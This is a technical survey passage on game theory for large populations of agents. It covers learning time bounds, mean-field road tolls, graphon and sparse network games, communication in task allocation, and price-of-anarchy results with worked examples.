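For ten agents with four options each, ε = 0.1 and a second-best profile just over 0.05 below the best, β must be about 351, which makes e^(4β) about 10^609. The game has only about a million profiles, so a computer could check them all.

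Maddux and colleagues argue that exponential growth in N is unavoidable without further assumptions, because finding a profile that nearly maximises a general potential is NP-hard. That argument depends on the unproved conjecture that P ≠ NP, and they leave direct lower bounds on the time for future work. Log-linear learning itself has this problem in a simple game where all agents receive 1 at one profile and 0 at every other. Until the agents are one switch away from that profile, all their options give the same payoff, so they choose at random. Thirty agents with two options each have about a billion profiles to search.

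This obstacle disappears when agents are interchangeable. If payoffs depend only on how many agents choose each option, and the rewarded profile has everyone on option 1, there are only N + 1 counts to search. Agents with Shah and Shin's clocks reach the rewarded count after on the order of N² revisions, and they stay there most of the time if β is somewhat above log N.

For interchangeable agents in general, Maddux and colleagues obtain a time bound of order N · (N^A/ε)^(1/max(ε, Δ)), up to logarithmic factors. Unlike Shah and Shin, they do not require φ to change gradually with the shares. The bound is polynomial in N, but it again requires at least four options. With four options, ε = 0.1 and a smaller Δ, the power of N is 41. A Δ larger than ε would lower the exponent, but Δ is often tiny in large games. In the two-server game with 100 users, for example, Δ is only about 0.0002 after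 scaling, although that game has too few options for the bound to apply.

They also study a binary version of log-linear learning, which reduces the work per revision. Instead of comparing all A options each time, an agent compares its current option with one other, drawn at random. The proven time bound for a given β is only eight times longer, so with many options the binary version may need less work overall.

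### Solving once for the whole population

A mean-field computation does not simulate the agents. Its backward and forward equations involve states, actions and time steps, but not the number of agents, N, so solving them takes the same work for a thousand agents as for a million. One computer can solve them once and publish the resulting rule, which every agent then applies to its own state. Only this last step takes work proportional to N. The rule is approximate, with an error that depends on N.

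The usual method repeats backward and forward passes until they agree. Tanaka, Nekouei and Johansson (2018), in *Linearly Solvable Mean-Field Road Traffic Games*, found a toll that makes a single backward pass sufficient. Drivers move between junctions, and driving from i to j has a fixed cost C_ij. The road operator chooses target proportions R_ij for the drivers leaving each junction. If K_i drivers are at junction i and K_ij of them go to j, each of those pays

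τ · [log(K_ij/K_i) − log R_ij],

where τ > 0 sets the strength of the toll. Drivers on a road with more than its target proportion pay, and drivers on a road with less receive money.

The computation starts with w_T(i) = e^(−C_T(i)/τ), where C_T(i) is the cost of ending the trip at junction i, and then works backward:

w_t(i) = Σ_j R_ij e^(−C_ij/τ) w_{t+1}(j).

At equilibrium, a driver at i goes to j with probability

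Q_ij = R_ij e^(−C_ij/τ) w_{t+1}(j)/w_t(i).

In a large population, the toll is τ log(Q_ij/R_ij). Substituting Q_ij shows that the driving cost, the toll and the expected cost from j onwards add up to −τ log w_t(i) for every j. Every road out of i therefore has the same total cost, so no driver can gain by choosing differently. The toll depends only on how drivers at a junction divide, not on how many are there, so no forward pass is needed.

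For example, suppose two roads lead to the destination, with costs of 1 and 2, equal targets and τ = 1. About 73% of drivers take the cheaper road and pay a toll of 0.38, while the others receive 0.62, so both groups have a total cost of 1.38. With τ = 0.1, nearly everyone takes the cheaper road.

Tanaka and colleagues tested the method on a grid with 100 cells and 70 time steps. Each cell has at most five choices, so the backward pass takes at most 35,000 multiplications, regardless of the number of drivers. Drivers kept to the shortest paths when the toll was weak and spread onto longer routes when it was strong.

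The rule is provably an approximate equilibrium whose error goes to zero as N grows, but the proof gives no rate. In the two-road example with 100 drivers, a driver who always takes the cheaper road saves about 0.003 compared with one who randomises. The finite-population correction to the toll is larger on less popular roads because it depends on the number of drivers on that road rather than on N.

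The method is fast because it makes strong assumptions. Drivers don't slow each other down, so congestion affects them only through the toll. They also fix their probabilities in advance and cannot react to the traffic they see. The method is therefore better suited to an operator who can impose this toll than to an observer who wants to predict ordinary traffic. *Linearly-Solvable Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Team Road Traffic Games* (2019) extends the toll to several teams of drivers and keeps the linear computation.

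### Sending less information

When agents differ, a central computer also needs information about each of them. In the model of Nekouei and colleagues, the computer searches for an average action z that equals the average of the agents' best responses to z. If every agent reports its parameter exactly, this z differs from the average that each agent faces at the true equilibrium by at most order 1/N. But the computer has to store N real numbers and calculate N best responses at each step.

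Instead, one can divide the possible parameter values into k cells and let each agent report only its cell, which takes log₂ k bits. The computer then needs only the number of agents in each cell. With a million agents and 16 cells, each agent sends 4 bits, and the computer stores about 383 bits instead of a million real numbers and calculates 16 best responses per step. The total number of bits sent is still proportional to N, but each agent reports only once.

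The rounding adds an error that does not shrink as N grows. This error is at most L_α/(1 − L_z) times the average rounding error, where L_α and L_z bound how strongly a best response depends on the agent's parameter and on the average action. For example, if L_α = 1, L_z = 1/2 and the parameters lie between 0 and 1, then 16 equal cells give an error of at most 1/16. Using one more bit per agent halves this bound.

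In some wireless games, users need no information about each other. *Large Player games on Wireless Networks* (Narayanan and Thegarajan, 2017) considers users who send data to one receiver, each with a limit on average power and on average queue length. A user's data rate is log₂(1 + s/(n₀ + I)), where s is its received power, n₀ is the noise and I is the total received power of the others. When I is large, the rate is nearly proportional to s, so the user should maximise its average received power, whatever the others do. If several policies do this equally well, smaller terms in the rate formula break the tie.

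Narayanan and Thegarajan prove that, if users fall into finitely many types, these policies form an exact equilibrium once the number of users exceeds some threshold. This is stronger than the usual mean-field guarantee of an approximate equilibrium. Each user can calculate its policy from its own data with a short series of linear programs, and needn't change it when others join. In seven simulated settings, the series contained four to seven programs and the threshold was one to four users.

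They contrast this with a best-response algorithm whose computation grows exponentially with the number of users. In their smallest setting, each additional user multiplies the number of combinations by 36, which gives about 10^14 for ten users. This comparison exaggerates the reduction in computation. Because a user's rate depends only on the total interference, an algorithm could build up the distribution of that total one user at a time, without listing every combination. The simulations stopped at four users, so they confirm that the threshold can be low but do not test the method in a large network.

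## What changes when agents affect only their neighbours?

Mean-field methods rely on each agent responding to a large population, in which independent fluctuations mostly cancel out. When an agent responds to only a few neighbours, the fluctuations can remain large. Suppose each of 10,000 radio users transmits with probability 1/2, independently of the rest. The share who transmit has a standard deviation of 0.005. But a user who can hear only two neighbours has a 1/4 chance that both are transmitting and a 1/4 chance that neither is. Adding users elsewhere in the network doesn't change these chances.

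An agent's position also matters. A user at the end of a row has one neighbour and a user in the middle has two, so they face different interference even if everyone transmits at the same power.

### A quadratic game on a network

Suppose agent i chooses an amount xᵢ ≥ 0 and receives

uᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ²/2 + Σⱼ gᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ.

The weight gᵢⱼ is positive if j's activity makes i's activity more valuable, negative if j interferes with i, and zero if i and j are not neighbours or if i = j. Agent i's best response is 1 + Σⱼ gᵢⱼxⱼ, or zero if this expression is negative.

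By the cross-derivative test, the game has an exact potential if and only if gᵢⱼ = gⱼᵢ for every pair. The potential is

P = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ²/2) + Σᵢ﹤ⱼ gᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ,

which counts each link once. Its Hessian is G − I, where G is the matrix of weights. P is therefore strictly concave exactly when the largest eigenvalue of G is below 1, and the game then has exactly one equilibrium.

For example, suppose an even number of users sit on a ring and each interferes with its two neighbours with weight −0.4. The largest eigenvalue is 0.8, and in the only equilibrium everyone chooses 1/1.8, or about 0.56. With a weight of −0.6, the largest eigenvalue is 1.2 and P is no longer concave. Everyone choosing 1/2.2, or about 0.45, is still an equilibrium, but so is every second user choosing 1 and the others 0. In that case the active users receive no interference, and the silent ones receive too much to gain by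 transmitting.

The population average in this alternating pattern is 1/2, but no user has neighbours whose average is 1/2. A calculation that replaced each user's neighbourhood average with the population average would find only the equilibrium at 0.45 and miss the alternating equilibria, which have a higher potential.

Whether the potential is concave depends on the largest eigenvalue of G, not the largest in absolute value. In the linear Cournot game, for example, the eigenvalues of G after rescaling are 1/2 and −(N − 1)/2. The first keeps the potential strictly concave, and the second causes the overshooting when all suppliers move at once.

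### Rings and stars

Now suppose neighbours help each other, with the same positive weight g on every link. On a ring, the eigenvalues of G are 2g cos(2πk/N) for k = 0, 1, …, N − 1. The largest is 2g, so the potential is strictly concave if g is below 1/2, however long the ring is.

In a star, one hub has links to all the other agents, which have no links to each other. The largest eigenvalue is g√(N − 1), so the potential is strictly concave only if g is below 1/√(N − 1). This limit is 0.1 for 101 agents and 0.01 for 10,001. The table shows the equilibrium choices for g = 0.05:

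| Agents | Everyone on the ring | Outer agents of the star | Hub of the star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.11 | 1.06 | 1.21 |
| 101 | 1.11 | 1.40 | 8 |
| 301 | 1.11 | 4.20 | 64 |
| 401 | 1.11 | no equilibrium | no equilibrium |

In a star of 401 agents, if the hub raises its choice by 1, each of the 400 outer agents responds by adding 0.05, and the hub then adds another 400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1. These increases continue forever unless the agents' choices have upper limits. The ring and the star have almost the same number of links, N and N − 1, so the average number of neighbours cannot predict the difference between them.

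Influence fades with distance on a long ring. With g = 0.25, if activity becomes slightly more valuable to one agent, the response shrinks to about 27% of its size with each step away from that agent. Five steps away, it is about 0.14% of that agent's own response. Simultaneous best responses also converge quickly, because the largest error at least halves each round for any N. Each agent only needs to know what its two neighbours chose, so the total work grows in proportion to N.

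### Dense networks and graphons

A network is dense if a typical agent's number of neighbours grows in proportion to N. The neighbours' fluctuations then average out again, but an agent's position in the network still matters. The limit of a growing dense network is a graphon, a symmetric function W(v, w) with values between 0 and 1. Each agent has a position between 0 and 1, and W(v, w) is either the strength of the interaction between agents at v and w or the probability that they are linked. One samples a network from a graphon by drawing N positions at random and linking each pair with probability W(v, w).

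Parise and Ozdaglar (2018), in *Graphon games*, study a continuum of agents who interact in this way. An agent at v responds to the local average

z(v) = ∫ W(v, w) x(w) dw,

where x(w) is the choice of the agent at w. In the quadratic version, the payoff is x − x²/2 + γxz, which corresponds to a weight of γ/N on each link of a finite network. Without the division by N, the total influence on an agent would grow without limit as it gained neighbours.

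In one of their examples, 75% of agents belong to one community and 25% to another. Two agents are linked with probability 0.8 if they are in the same community and 0.1 otherwise. With γ = 0.8, agents in the large community choose about 1.97 at equilibrium, and those in the small one choose about 1.33. If all agents instead responded to the population average multiplied by the overall link density, they would each choose about 1.75.

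Parise and Ozdaglar prove that an equilibrium exists if payoffs are smooth and strongly concave in an agent's own choice, and choices come from convex, closed sets within a common bound. Strong concavity means that the curvature stays at least some fixed distance from zero. The equilibrium is unique if

(ℓ/μ) λ < 1,

where μ is the minimum curvature, ℓ bounds how strongly the local average affects the marginal payoff, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the graphon. In the quadratic game, this becomes |γ|λ < 1. In the example with two communities, λ is about 0.60, so the condition holds.

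This condition makes the best-response map a contraction, which is more than uniqueness requires when agents interfere with each other. For example, if W equals a constant p everywhere and γ is negative, the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 1/(1 − γp), however large |γ| is. The theorem guarantees uniqueness only when |γ|p < 1.

When the uniqueness condition holds, Parise and Ozdaglar bound the root-mean-square difference between agents' equilibrium choices in the continuum game and in a finite game on a network sampled from the graphon W. With high probability, the difference is at most of order √(log N/N) if W varies smoothly, and (log N/N)^(1/4) if W has jumps, as it does between communities. For N = 10,000, these expressions are about 0.03 and 0.17, before multiplying by a constant. A few agents may still be much further from the prediction, because the bound is on an average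 over agents.

Another simulation placed agents along a street, where they interact more strongly with those nearby, and used 500 sampled networks for each population size N. The differences shrank as N grew. At the continuum equilibrium, agents at the ends of the street choose 1, while those in the middle choose about 1.07 if neighbours help each other (γ = 0.5) and about 0.94 if they interfere (γ = −0.5).

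A planner can use the graphon to decide which agents to support without knowing every link. *Low-Rank Graphon Estimation* (2025) extends this approach to a planner who observes one network but does not know the graphon that generated it.

### Planning ahead on a dense network

Caines and Huang (2020), in *Graphon Mean Field Games and the GMFG Equations*, combine graphons with agents whose states change over time. Each node of the network holds a cluster of agents with its own distribution of states. An agent responds to the distribution in its own cluster and to the other clusters' distributions, weighted by the links between the nodes. In the limit there is one forward–backward system for each position in the graphon, and the systems are coupled because every agent's plan depends on the distributions at other positions.

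A unique solution provably exists if the map from the distributions agents expect to the distributions their plans produce is a contraction. This condition is easier to satisfy when the interaction is weak or the time horizon is short.

When agents in a finite network follow the resulting strategies, the most that any one of them can gain by deviating tends to zero as the number of nodes and the size of the smallest cluster grow without limit and each node's links approach the graphon. The theorem gives no rate. Convergence in the cut norm, the usual measure of distance between graphs, is not enough. An approximate equilibrium has to hold for the agents at every node, but the cut norm compares total weights between groups of nodes, so a single node with unusual links hardly affects it.

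The stronger requirement excludes some natural networks. Suppose W equals 1/2 everywhere and a coin toss decides whether each link exists. Every weight is then 0 or 1 and differs from W by 1/2, so the average difference at a node stays at 1/2 as the network grows. The theorem therefore does not cover this network, although Parise and Ozdaglar's result covers one-shot games on it.

According to *Stochastic Graphon Games with Interventions* (2025), Tangpi and Zhou, among others, proved that equilibria of dynamic network games converge to the equilibrium of the graphon game. *Risk-sensitive linear-quadratic-Gaussian graphon mean-field games* (2026) proves an approximate-equilibrium result for risk-sensitive agents. Each agent's objective contains the exponential of its cost, so the usual mean-square error estimates are not enough.

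### Sparse networks

A ring has only N of the roughly N²/2 possible links, so its graphon is zero everywhere, the same as for a network with no links. Sparse networks therefore need a different notion of limit, such as local weak convergence, which describes what the network looks like from a randomly chosen node. A sequence of networks converges in this sense if, for every fixed distance, the distribution of neighbourhoods out to that distance converges.

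Around any node, a long ring looks like a line running in both directions, so its limit is an infinite line. The star has no such limit because a random node is almost certainly an outer agent, which has N − 2 other agents two steps away, and that number grows with N.

*A case study on stochastic games on large graphs* (2020) argues that the limit of its sparse games should match the equilibrium on the infinite limit graph. *Stochastic Games on Large Sparse Graphs* (2026) develops a general framework, for one-shot and dynamic games, in which a game with infinitely many players approximates large finite ones. *Potential Games on Unimodular Random Graphs* (2026) applies the same notion of a limit to potential games, but describes the theory of games on sparse networks as still limited.

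Huang and Caines (2026), in *Mean Field Games: Large Sparse Network Limits and Laplexion Dynamics*, bring back averaging by putting many agents at each node. Their ring has N nodes with N₁ agents each. In a simplified version, the state x of an agent at node k changes at the rate

Ax + u + Dx̄ₖ + κN²(x̄ₖ₋₁ − 2x̄ₖ + x̄ₖ₊₁),

plus random noise. Here u is the agent's control, x̄ₖ is the average state at node k, and A, D and κ > 0 are constants. The agent loses u² + Q(x − ρx̄ₖ − c)² per unit of time, so it wants to stay close to a target that depends on its own cluster's average.

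If the nodes are 1/N apart on a circle of length 1, the expression multiplied by κ approaches the second derivative of the average state along the circle. Let m(t, v) be the average state at position v. The limit equations are

∂m/∂t = κ ∂²m/∂v² + (A + D − Π)m − S,

∂S/∂t = (Π − A)S − κΠ ∂²m/∂v² + (Qρ − ΠD)m + Qc.

An agent at v uses the control u = −Πx − S(t, v). This has the same form as in Caines's example with quadratic losses, except that Π changes with time and S also depends on the agent's position. The first equation runs forward in time and the second backward. The term κ ∂²m/∂v², which also describes heat spreading along a wire, evens out differences between neighbouring clusters.

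Huang and Caines prove that these equations have a unique solution if the time horizon is short or the coupling is weak. If the solution is smooth enough, the controls form an epsilon-equilibrium of the finite game, with epsilon tending to zero as N grows. This holds even if a deviating agent can observe everyone's state. Again, the result does not include a rate of convergence.

The proof requires the number of agents per node, N₁, to grow faster than N³, which is already a million for a ring of 100 nodes. The clusters have to be large because the factor N² magnifies random differences between neighbouring averages. The proof bounds the mean-square error in the interaction term by a quantity of order N³/N₁. Adding up the fluctuations separately for each wave pattern on the ring gives an error of order N²/N₁, so somewhat smaller clusters may be enough.

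A similar result has been proved for a torus, a square grid whose opposite edges are joined. With N × N nodes, N₁ must grow faster than N² log N, which is only about 230 for 100 nodes (N = 10).

The network in these results is sparse between clusters, but each agent still interacts with many others at its own node and at neighbouring nodes. The model could suit districts of a power grid, but the theorem does not apply to a ring with only one radio user at each node.

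### When agents cannot see everyone

Agents may lack information about the network or each other's choices. In dense networks, not knowing the exact links does little harm. Parise and Ozdaglar show that, under regularity conditions, agents who know the graphon but not the actual network can use the graphon equilibrium as an approximate equilibrium.

Not knowing what other agents choose can be more damaging. In the task game of Collins and colleagues, a vehicle values a task at zero if another vehicle has reported picking it, and at full value otherwise. If all vehicles report to each other, the total value of the covered tasks is an exact potential, so a pure equilibrium exists.

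If some of the reports are missing, there may be no pure equilibrium. Collins and colleagues give an example with three vehicles whose reports run in a circle. In a simplified version, each vehicle can choose a shared task worth 0.9 or a private task worth 0.7, and sees only the vehicle before it in the circle. Each therefore chooses the shared task only if the vehicle before it has not. Three vehicles in a circle cannot alternate, so at least one would always switch. Four can alternate, but then two of them both do the shared task.

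Collins and colleagues study how much communication is enough. They assume that all vehicles could do different tasks at once and that no vehicle has two options of equal value. With full communication, the game then has a strict equilibrium, in which any vehicle would do worse by switching alone, and no two vehicles do the same task. Their algorithm starts from one such equilibrium and has vehicle j report to vehicle i only if i could do j's task and would prefer that task to its own.

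With exactly these reports, the chosen equilibrium is the only one, so the worst outcome is at least as good as with full communication. If the chosen equilibrium has the highest possible total value, the vehicles can settle only on that equilibrium. The vehicle with the most valuable task needs no information, the vehicle with the next most valuable needs to know at most that the top task is taken, and so on down the list. If any report is missing, the chosen profile is no longer an equilibrium.

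However, adding reports can create worse equilibria. In one of the paper's examples, four vehicles share tasks worth 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and vehicle 4 cannot do the task worth 0.8. With five of the twelve possible reports, the only equilibrium is the best assignment, which has a total value of 3. Adding a sixth report, from vehicle 3 to vehicle 2, creates another equilibrium in which these two swap tasks. Vehicle 4 receives no report from vehicle 2, so it picks the task worth 0.7 that vehicle 2 is already doing. Nobody does the task worth 0.6, and the total falls to 2.4.

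The reduction in communication can be large when each vehicle has few options. Collins and colleagues tested games with up to 1,000 vehicles, each with ten randomly chosen tasks and one fallback task of its own. A vehicle with 11 options needs at most ten reports, so 1,000 vehicles need at most 10,000 reports, compared with 999,000 for full communication. The computation took milliseconds, and its running time grows at most with the square of the number of vehicles if the number of options stays fixed.

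The planner needs to know every vehicle's options in advance, and in a disaster area the surviving links may not be the ones on the list. If the surviving links include all the reports that the algorithm would select for some strict equilibrium, an equilibrium exists. Otherwise, an equilibrium may not exist, and in any that does, at least two vehicles do the same task. It is still an open question which of these less connected networks have an equilibrium.

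## How good is the equilibrium for the system as a whole?

The two-server game has a strictly concave potential and a single equilibrium, but its users could wait less on average. In the version with a continuum of users, a share m waits m on server A and the rest wait 3/2 − m on server B, so the average delay is

m² + (1 − m)(3/2 − m) = 2m² − (5/2)m + 3/2.

The average delay is lowest where its derivative, 4m − 5/2, is zero. The best split puts 5/8 of the users on A, with an average delay of 23/32, or 0.71875. At the equilibrium, m = 3/4 and everyone waits 0.75, which is 24/23 times as long.

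The best split is not an equilibrium, because users on A wait 0.625 and users on B wait 0.875, so those on B want to move. The potential has its maximum elsewhere because it gives congestion only half the weight that total payoff does:

| | Congestion on A | Fixed delay on B | Congestion on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | −m²/2 | −(1 − m)/2 | −(1 − m)²/2 |
| Total payoff | −m² | −(1 − m)/2 | −(1 − m)² |

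Both functions count B's fixed delay in full, but the potential gives it too much weight relative to congestion, so too few users end up on B.

### Tolls

A user who joins A waits m and also makes everyone else there wait slightly longer. With N users, the newcomer adds 1/N to the delay of about mN others, which comes to m in total. On B, the total added delay is 1 − m. If each user pays a toll equal to the delay it causes others, delay plus toll is 2m on A and 5/2 − 2m on B. These are equal at m = 5/8, where the tolls are 5/8 on A and 3/8 on B, in units of delay.

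Only the difference between the tolls affects choices, so a toll of 1/4 on A alone would also produce the best split. Every user would then bear a cost of 0.875, compared with 0.75 without a toll, so users gain only if they get the money back. For example, the operator could charge each user of A 3/32 and pay each user of B 5/32, in which case the payments cancel out and everyone bears a cost of 0.71875.

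On a general road network, the corresponding toll on a link with delay c(u) at load u is u·c′(u). If u·c(u) is convex on every link, a flow minimises total delay exactly when it is an equilibrium with these tolls. In *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) credit this general result to earlier traffic researchers.

### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy is the ratio of the worst equilibrium's total cost to the lowest possible total cost. It is 24/23 for the two servers with a continuum of users. For a class of games, it is the highest ratio of any game in the class.

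A small change to the servers produces a much higher ratio. Suppose the delay on B is 1 however many users it has, while the delay on A is still m. Then A is never slower than B, so everyone uses A and waits 1. If half of them used B instead, half would wait 1/2 and half would wait 1, for an average of 3/4, so the ratio is 4/3.

Roughgarden and Tardos proved that 4/3 is the worst possible ratio for a continuum of drivers when all delays are affine (a constant plus a multiple of the load). The bound holds for networks of any size, with any number of origins and destinations.

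There is a short way to derive it. Let link ℓ have the delay a_ℓu + b_ℓ, and let u_ℓ be its load at equilibrium and v_ℓ its load under the best routing. At equilibrium every driver is on a fastest route. If the delays stayed at their equilibrium values, rerouting the drivers could not reduce the total, so

Σ (a_ℓu_ℓ + b_ℓ)u_ℓ ≤ Σ (a_ℓu_ℓ + b_ℓ)v_ℓ.

The left side is the equilibrium's total delay, C. On the right, u_ℓv_ℓ is at most v_ℓ² + u_ℓ²/4 because (v_ℓ − u_ℓ/2)² cannot be negative, so the right side is at most C* + C/4, where C* is the lowest possible total delay. Rearranging gives C ≤ (4/3)C*.

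Steeper delays can make the equilibrium much worse. If the delay on A is m^p and the delay on B is still 1, the ratio is about 2.15 for p = 4 and 3.5 for p = 10, and it grows without limit as p rises. Roughgarden and Tardos showed that, however steep the delays, the total delay at equilibrium is no higher than under the best routing of twice as much traffic, provided that delays are continuous and never fall as load rises.

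Adding a road can also make an equilibrium worse, an effect known as Braess's paradox. Suppose drivers have two routes, each with one link whose delay equals the share of drivers on it and one link whose delay is always 1, in opposite orders. Half the drivers take each route, and each trip takes 3/2. If a shortcut with zero delay then lets drivers use both variable-delay links and neither fixed-delay link, everyone takes it and each trip takes 2. The best routing would leave the shortcut unused, so the ratio of equilibrium to optimal delay is again 4/3.

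### When the equilibrium is already efficient

Sandholm gives a condition under which a population game needs no tolls. The game must have a potential, and its payoffs must all be homogeneous of the same degree k, with k above −1, meaning that multiplying all the shares by a factor t multiplies every payoff by t^k. Total payoff is then k + 1 times a potential, so the same distributions maximise both.

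In a congestion game, this means that the delay on each link at load u is c(u) = αu^k, with the same k for every link but possibly different α. A 1% rise in load then raises the delay by about k% on every link. The toll u·c′(u) equals k times the delay, so adding tolls would multiply the cost of every route by k + 1 and leave drivers' choices unchanged. If delays rise with load, the potential is concave and every equilibrium minimises total delay.

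The two servers do not meet this condition only because of B's fixed delay of 1/2. Without that delay, half the users would choose each server, which is also the best split.

Homogeneous payoffs don't rule out poor equilibria when the potential has several peaks. In the game with two messaging services, payoffs are homogeneous of degree 1, but the even split is an equilibrium with an average payoff of 1/2 when 1 is possible. Sandholm shows that, under a wide class of adjustment processes, the stable equilibria of homogeneous games are those that are at least locally efficient, so the even split is unstable.

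### Agents who are not negligible

The bound is higher when a finite number of drivers must each choose a single route. Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein (2005), in *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow*, proved that with affine delays the price of anarchy is exactly 5/2 if all agents are the same size, and about 2.618 if sizes differ. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, in *The Price of Anarchy of Finite Congestion Games*, independently found the 5/2 bound.

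Three agents are enough to reach 5/2. Suppose they sit in a circle and each owns a large and a small machine, and the delay on a machine equals the number of agents using it. Each agent can use either its own two machines, or both of the other agents' large machines and the next agent's small one. If all use their own machines, each has a total delay of 2. If all choose the other option, every large machine has two users and every small one has one, so each agent's delay is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. An agent who switched back alone would share its large machine with two others and its small machine with one, for a delay of 3 + 2 = 5, so nobody gains by switching and this is an equilibrium.

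The proof of the upper bound resembles the one for the continuum, except that an agent who switches to a link with u users brings the number to u + 1. The term u_ℓv_ℓ therefore becomes (u_ℓ + 1)v_ℓ. For whole numbers this is at most (5/3)v_ℓ² + (1/3)u_ℓ², which gives C ≤ (5/3)C* + C/3 and hence C ≤ (5/2)C*.

Adding agents does not necessarily lower the ratio. A hundred separate copies of the circle have 300 agents, and the ratio is still 5/2. The ratio approaches the continuum's value if each agent's share of the load shrinks towards zero. On a fixed network with continuous delays, if N drivers each contribute 1/N of the traffic, their equilibria approach those of the continuum as N grows, so with affine delays the ratio ends up at 4/3 or less. In the two-server game, the ratio goes up and down before settling close to 24/23, or about 1.04, with many users. It is 1 with four users and about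 1.08 with five, when the equilibrium has four users on A and a total delay of 3.9, compared with 3.6 for the best split.

These bounds concern total cost. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias also considered the cost of the worst-off agent. When agents have different sets of options, that cost at the worst equilibrium can exceed its lowest possible value by a factor that grows like √N, even with affine delays.

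Even the best equilibrium can be worse than the optimum. *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria* (2005) shows that the best equilibrium of a congestion game with linear delays has a total delay at most 1.6 times the minimum, and that in some games it is about 1.577 times the minimum.

### Bidding for capacity

An operator who does not know how much users value capacity can ask them to bid for it. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, study a mechanism in which each user pays its bid and receives a share of a link proportional to that bid. Welfare is the total value that users get from their capacity. It excludes payments because they only move money from users to the operator.

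Let user i's value for a share d of the link be Uᵢ(d), an increasing, concave and smooth function that is not negative at zero. If users treat the price per unit of capacity as fixed, each bids until Uᵢ′(d) equals the price. All users with a positive share then have the same marginal value, and total value is as high as possible. But a user's own bid also raises the price. A user who takes this into account stops earlier, where

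Uᵢ′(d)(1 − d) = price.

The factor 1 − d hardly matters to a user with a small share, but it leads a user with a large share to bid less. Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that the total value at equilibrium is still at least 3/4 of the maximum.

The worst case has one user who values the whole link at 1 and a large number who each value it at about 1/2. The best allocation gives the whole link to the first user. At equilibrium that user takes only half, because its marginal value of 1, multiplied by 1 − 1/2, then equals the small users' marginal value of 1/2. The total value is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. The loss approaches one quarter as the number of small users goes to infinity, because the large user still has half the link. The loss would go to zero if every user's share did.

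The 3/4 bound also holds on networks where users bid separately for each link. For a single link, Altman and colleagues describe a proposal to close the gap between the equilibrium and the optimum by charging users different prices for the same bid.

### Marginal-contribution payoffs

When the agents are machines, a designer can often choose their payoffs directly. Let W(a) be the total welfare of profile a. The marginal-contribution payoff of agent i is

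uᵢ(a) = W(a) − W(∅, a₋ᵢ),

where ∅ means that agent i chooses nothing. The second term does not depend on agent i's choice, so W is an exact potential, and any profile that maximises welfare is an equilibrium.

In the two-server game with k users on A, this payoff is −k/N − (k − 1)/N for each user on A. The first term is the user's own delay and the second is the delay it causes the other k − 1 users, so the rule has the same effect as a toll. The payoffs need not add up to W. If two drones do the same task and its value counts only once, each drone's payoff is zero because the other would have done the task anyway, even though the task adds to W. This doesn't matter for programmed drones, but it does if the payoffs are money that someone has to pay out.

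When welfare is the potential, the profile with the highest welfare is an equilibrium, but there may be other equilibria with lower welfare. In Borowski and Marden's three-resource example, welfare is 2.5N at the best equilibrium, where the first group uses resource 1 and the second uses resource 2. It is only 2N at another equilibrium, where the first group uses resource 2 and the second uses resource 3.

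In the poor equilibrium, resource 2 has exactly the N/2 users required for its full value. If an agent of the first group moves to resource 1, it adds 2 there but removes 3 from resource 2. If an agent of the second group moves to resource 2, it adds nothing there and removes 1 from resource 3. If both move, resource 2 keeps its value and welfare rises by 1. After t such pairs have moved, welfare is 2N + t, and no agent can gain by moving alone. Every t from 0 to N/2 therefore gives an equilibrium, and only t = N/2 is optimal. The agents can move from one equilibrium to the next only in pairs, or through the occasional mistakes that log-linear learning allows.

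### Computing the worst case exactly

*Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (Singh and Brown, 2026) gives a method for computing how bad a pure equilibrium can be when agents may be unable to observe each other. In the model, a resource of value v contributes v·w(k) to welfare if k agents choose it, with w(1) = 1. An agent's payoff from a resource depends on its value and on how many of the agents it can observe are using it. The designer chooses this payoff rule without knowing which resources and options the agents will have.

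Singh and Brown define the price of anarchy as equilibrium welfare divided by the highest possible welfare, so here 1 is ideal and lower values are worse. They use linear programming to find the lowest ratio over all games with a given w, payoff rule and observation network. Only two options per agent matter: its choice at the worst equilibrium and its choice at the optimum. They therefore sort resources by how many agents use them only at the equilibrium, how many only at the optimum, and how many at both. The program's unknowns are the total values of the resources in each category. It holds equilibrium welfare at 1, requires that no agent gain by switching, and maximises welfare at the optimum.

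The size of the program depends on how many classes of agent there are. Agents in the same class observe, and can be observed by, the same agents. In one version, a single class of κ agents gives 2κ² + 2 constraints, and if there are several classes, their individual counts are multiplied together. A hundred agents who all observe each other form one class, which gives 20,002 constraints. If each of the hundred is in a class of its own, there are 4^100 constraints, or about 1.6 × 10^60. The method is exact for any network, but it is practical only for networks with few classes.

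If each additional user of a resource adds at least as much welfare as the one before, no payoff rule for n agents can guarantee a ratio above n/w(n), whatever the agents observe. Suppose each agent has a private resource, all can use one common resource, and every resource has a value of 1. If all use their private resources, welfare is n. An agent who moved alone to the common resource would gain nothing, although welfare would be w(n) if everyone moved. With w(k) = k² and ten agents, the guarantee is therefore at most 1/10. Singh and Brown prove that agents who ignore each other completely and value each resource at v achieve the bound, so better communication cannot improve the guarantee.

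The results are different when a resource's value counts only once, however many agents choose it, as with the drones' tasks. According to earlier work cited by Singh and Brown, the best payoff rule guarantees 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the optimum if all agents observe each other. Marginal-contribution payoffs guarantee less. Suppose agent 1 can do task X or task Y, both worth 1, and agent 2 can do X or a worthless task. If agent 1 does X and agent 2 does the worthless task, neither gains by switching, and welfare is 1 instead of 2. To do better, a rule has to reward agent 2 for joining agent 1 on X, so that agent 1 switches to Y. But if a rule rewards duplication, welfare is no longer the game's potential, and in other games the best assignment may not be an equilibrium.

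If even one agent cannot observe one other agent, no rule can guarantee more than 1/2. In the same example, if agent 1 cannot observe agent 2, both may do X, and agent 1 has no reason to move to Y. Marginal-contribution payoffs still guarantee 1/2 as long as at least one agent in every pair observes the other. If κ agents observe nobody and the rest observe everyone, the best possible guarantee is 1/(1 + κ), and marginal-contribution payoffs achieve it. With three such agents out of 15, the guarantee is 1/4.

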